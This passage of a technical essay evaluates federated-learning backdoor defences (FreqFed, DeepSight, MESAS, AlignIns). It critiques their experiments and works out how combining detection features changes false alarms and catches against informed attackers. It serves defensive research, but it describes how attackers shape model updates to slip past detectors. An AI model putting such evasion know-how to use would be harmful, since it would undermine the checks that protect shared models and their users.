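The high-frequency test can't show that FreqFed detects a hidden backdoor, because there was no working backdoor to detect. On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy was 85.3% without a defence and 85.1% with FreqFed, so it's unclear whether the filter rejected any clients. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 83.9% without a defence to 96.6% with FreqFed. The filter probably rejected malicious clients there, but those clients were reducing main-task accuracy, which a successful backdoor attack avoids.

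Fereidooni and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't plant a backdoor without changing the low frequencies. If they are right, FreqFed's features are tied to the attack's effect. That would be the strongest argument for the method, and it would also explain why the backdoor failed on both datasets.

However, the attack may have been a poor one. It repeatedly reset the low frequencies to honest values during training, which could have undone what the model had just learned. Resetting any other eighth of the coefficients might have had the same effect. The drop in MNIST accuracy also suggests that the procedure damaged the model in general.

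Fereidooni and colleagues also say that converting the coefficients back into weights involves approximations, which left significant differences in the low frequencies. But the DCT has an exact inverse, apart from tiny rounding errors. If the conversion did cause significant differences, the attack was probably implemented incorrectly, and it neither kept the low frequencies similar to those of an honest update nor planted a backdoor.

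The earlier formula gives another reason to doubt that a backdoor needs low frequencies. If the direction $g$ that strengthens the backdoor is unrelated to the order of the weights, about seven eighths of its squared length lies in the frequencies that FreqFed discards. Even if the low frequencies held half of it, a hidden change would only have to be about 1.4 times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same immediate effect. A backdoor would need low frequencies only if they held nearly all of $g$, and Fereidooni and colleagues don't report measuring this.

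The weak-attack explanation therefore seems more likely, though the test doesn't settle it. A useful control would hold a random eighth of the coefficients at honest values instead. If the backdoor then worked, that would show it depends on low frequencies in particular. If it still failed, the original test would provide no evidence about frequency.

### What combining features buys and costs

A server that checks several features forces the attacker to satisfy several constraints at once. Computing more numbers per update doesn't help much by itself. On a classifier with ten labels, DeepSight computes 50 numbers (ten NEUPs, three sets of ten DDifs and ten bias changes) for a model that may have millions of parameters. Combining features helps if making one look honest disturbs another or weakens the backdoor.

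How much an informed attacker reduces detection depends on how the server combines the results. Suppose three independent features each flag 5% of honest clients and 60% of malicious ones, and the attacker manipulates one feature so that it flags the attacker only 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest client.

| The server rejects a client flagged by | Honest clients rejected | Ordinary attackers caught | Informed attackers caught |
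|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature | 14.3% | 93.6% | 84.8% |
| At least two features | 0.7% | 64.8% | 38.4% |
| All three features | 0.01% | 21.6% | 1.8% |

The strictest rule catches the most attackers, but it nearly triples the false alarms. With six such features, it would reject 26.5% of honest clients. AlignIns uses this kind of rule, which may help explain its many false alarms in Abacha and colleagues' tests.

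Real features aren't independent. NEUPs and the cosine between bias changes both use the output layer, so an attacker who makes that layer look honest may fool both. An honest client with unusual data may also fail several checks at once. This overlap keeps the total number of false alarms down, but the same clients keep getting rejected.

DeepSight averages the clusterings from its three features and then votes within each cluster, rather than simply counting flags. This reduces the influence of any one feature, whether or not the attacker has fooled it. If an attacker fools two of the three, the remaining one may not be enough to separate the attacker from honest clients.

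Krauß and Dmitrienko circumvented all nine published defences they examined, which did not include DeepSight or FreqFed. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes later attacks that persistently evade leading defences.

Krauß and Dmitrienko's own defence, MESAS, relies on combination. It computes six measures for the whole model and for each layer:

- the Euclidean and cosine distances from the global model
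- the number of parameters that increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change and the smallest change other than zero

They chose these measures because an attacker who adjusts one tends to disturb another. For example, rescaling an update to an ordinary length also changes the angle between the client's model and the global model.

To limit false alarms, MESAS first tests whether the clients' values for a measure are spread evenly around the median. If they aren't, it splits the clients into two clusters and rejects the smaller one. It repeats this until no test finds anything unusual. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 layers there are 126 sets of values, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 72% of rounds without an attacker would have at least one.

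In Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests, MESAS caused little loss of main-task accuracy. With 9 of 20 clients malicious and 30% attack data on IID CIFAR-10, it reduced backdoor accuracy from 62.0% to 2.0%. Main-task accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 63.6% when the server averaged only the honest clients' updates. When the clients' data differed widely, backdoor accuracy fell from 77.4% to 2.4%.

Their argument that attackers can't match all six measures is less conclusive. Part of it is that ordinary training can't easily adjust some of the measures, such as the number of parameters that increased. This makes evasion harder for an attacker who relies on training, but it doesn't rule out a harmful update whose six measures all have ordinary values in every layer.
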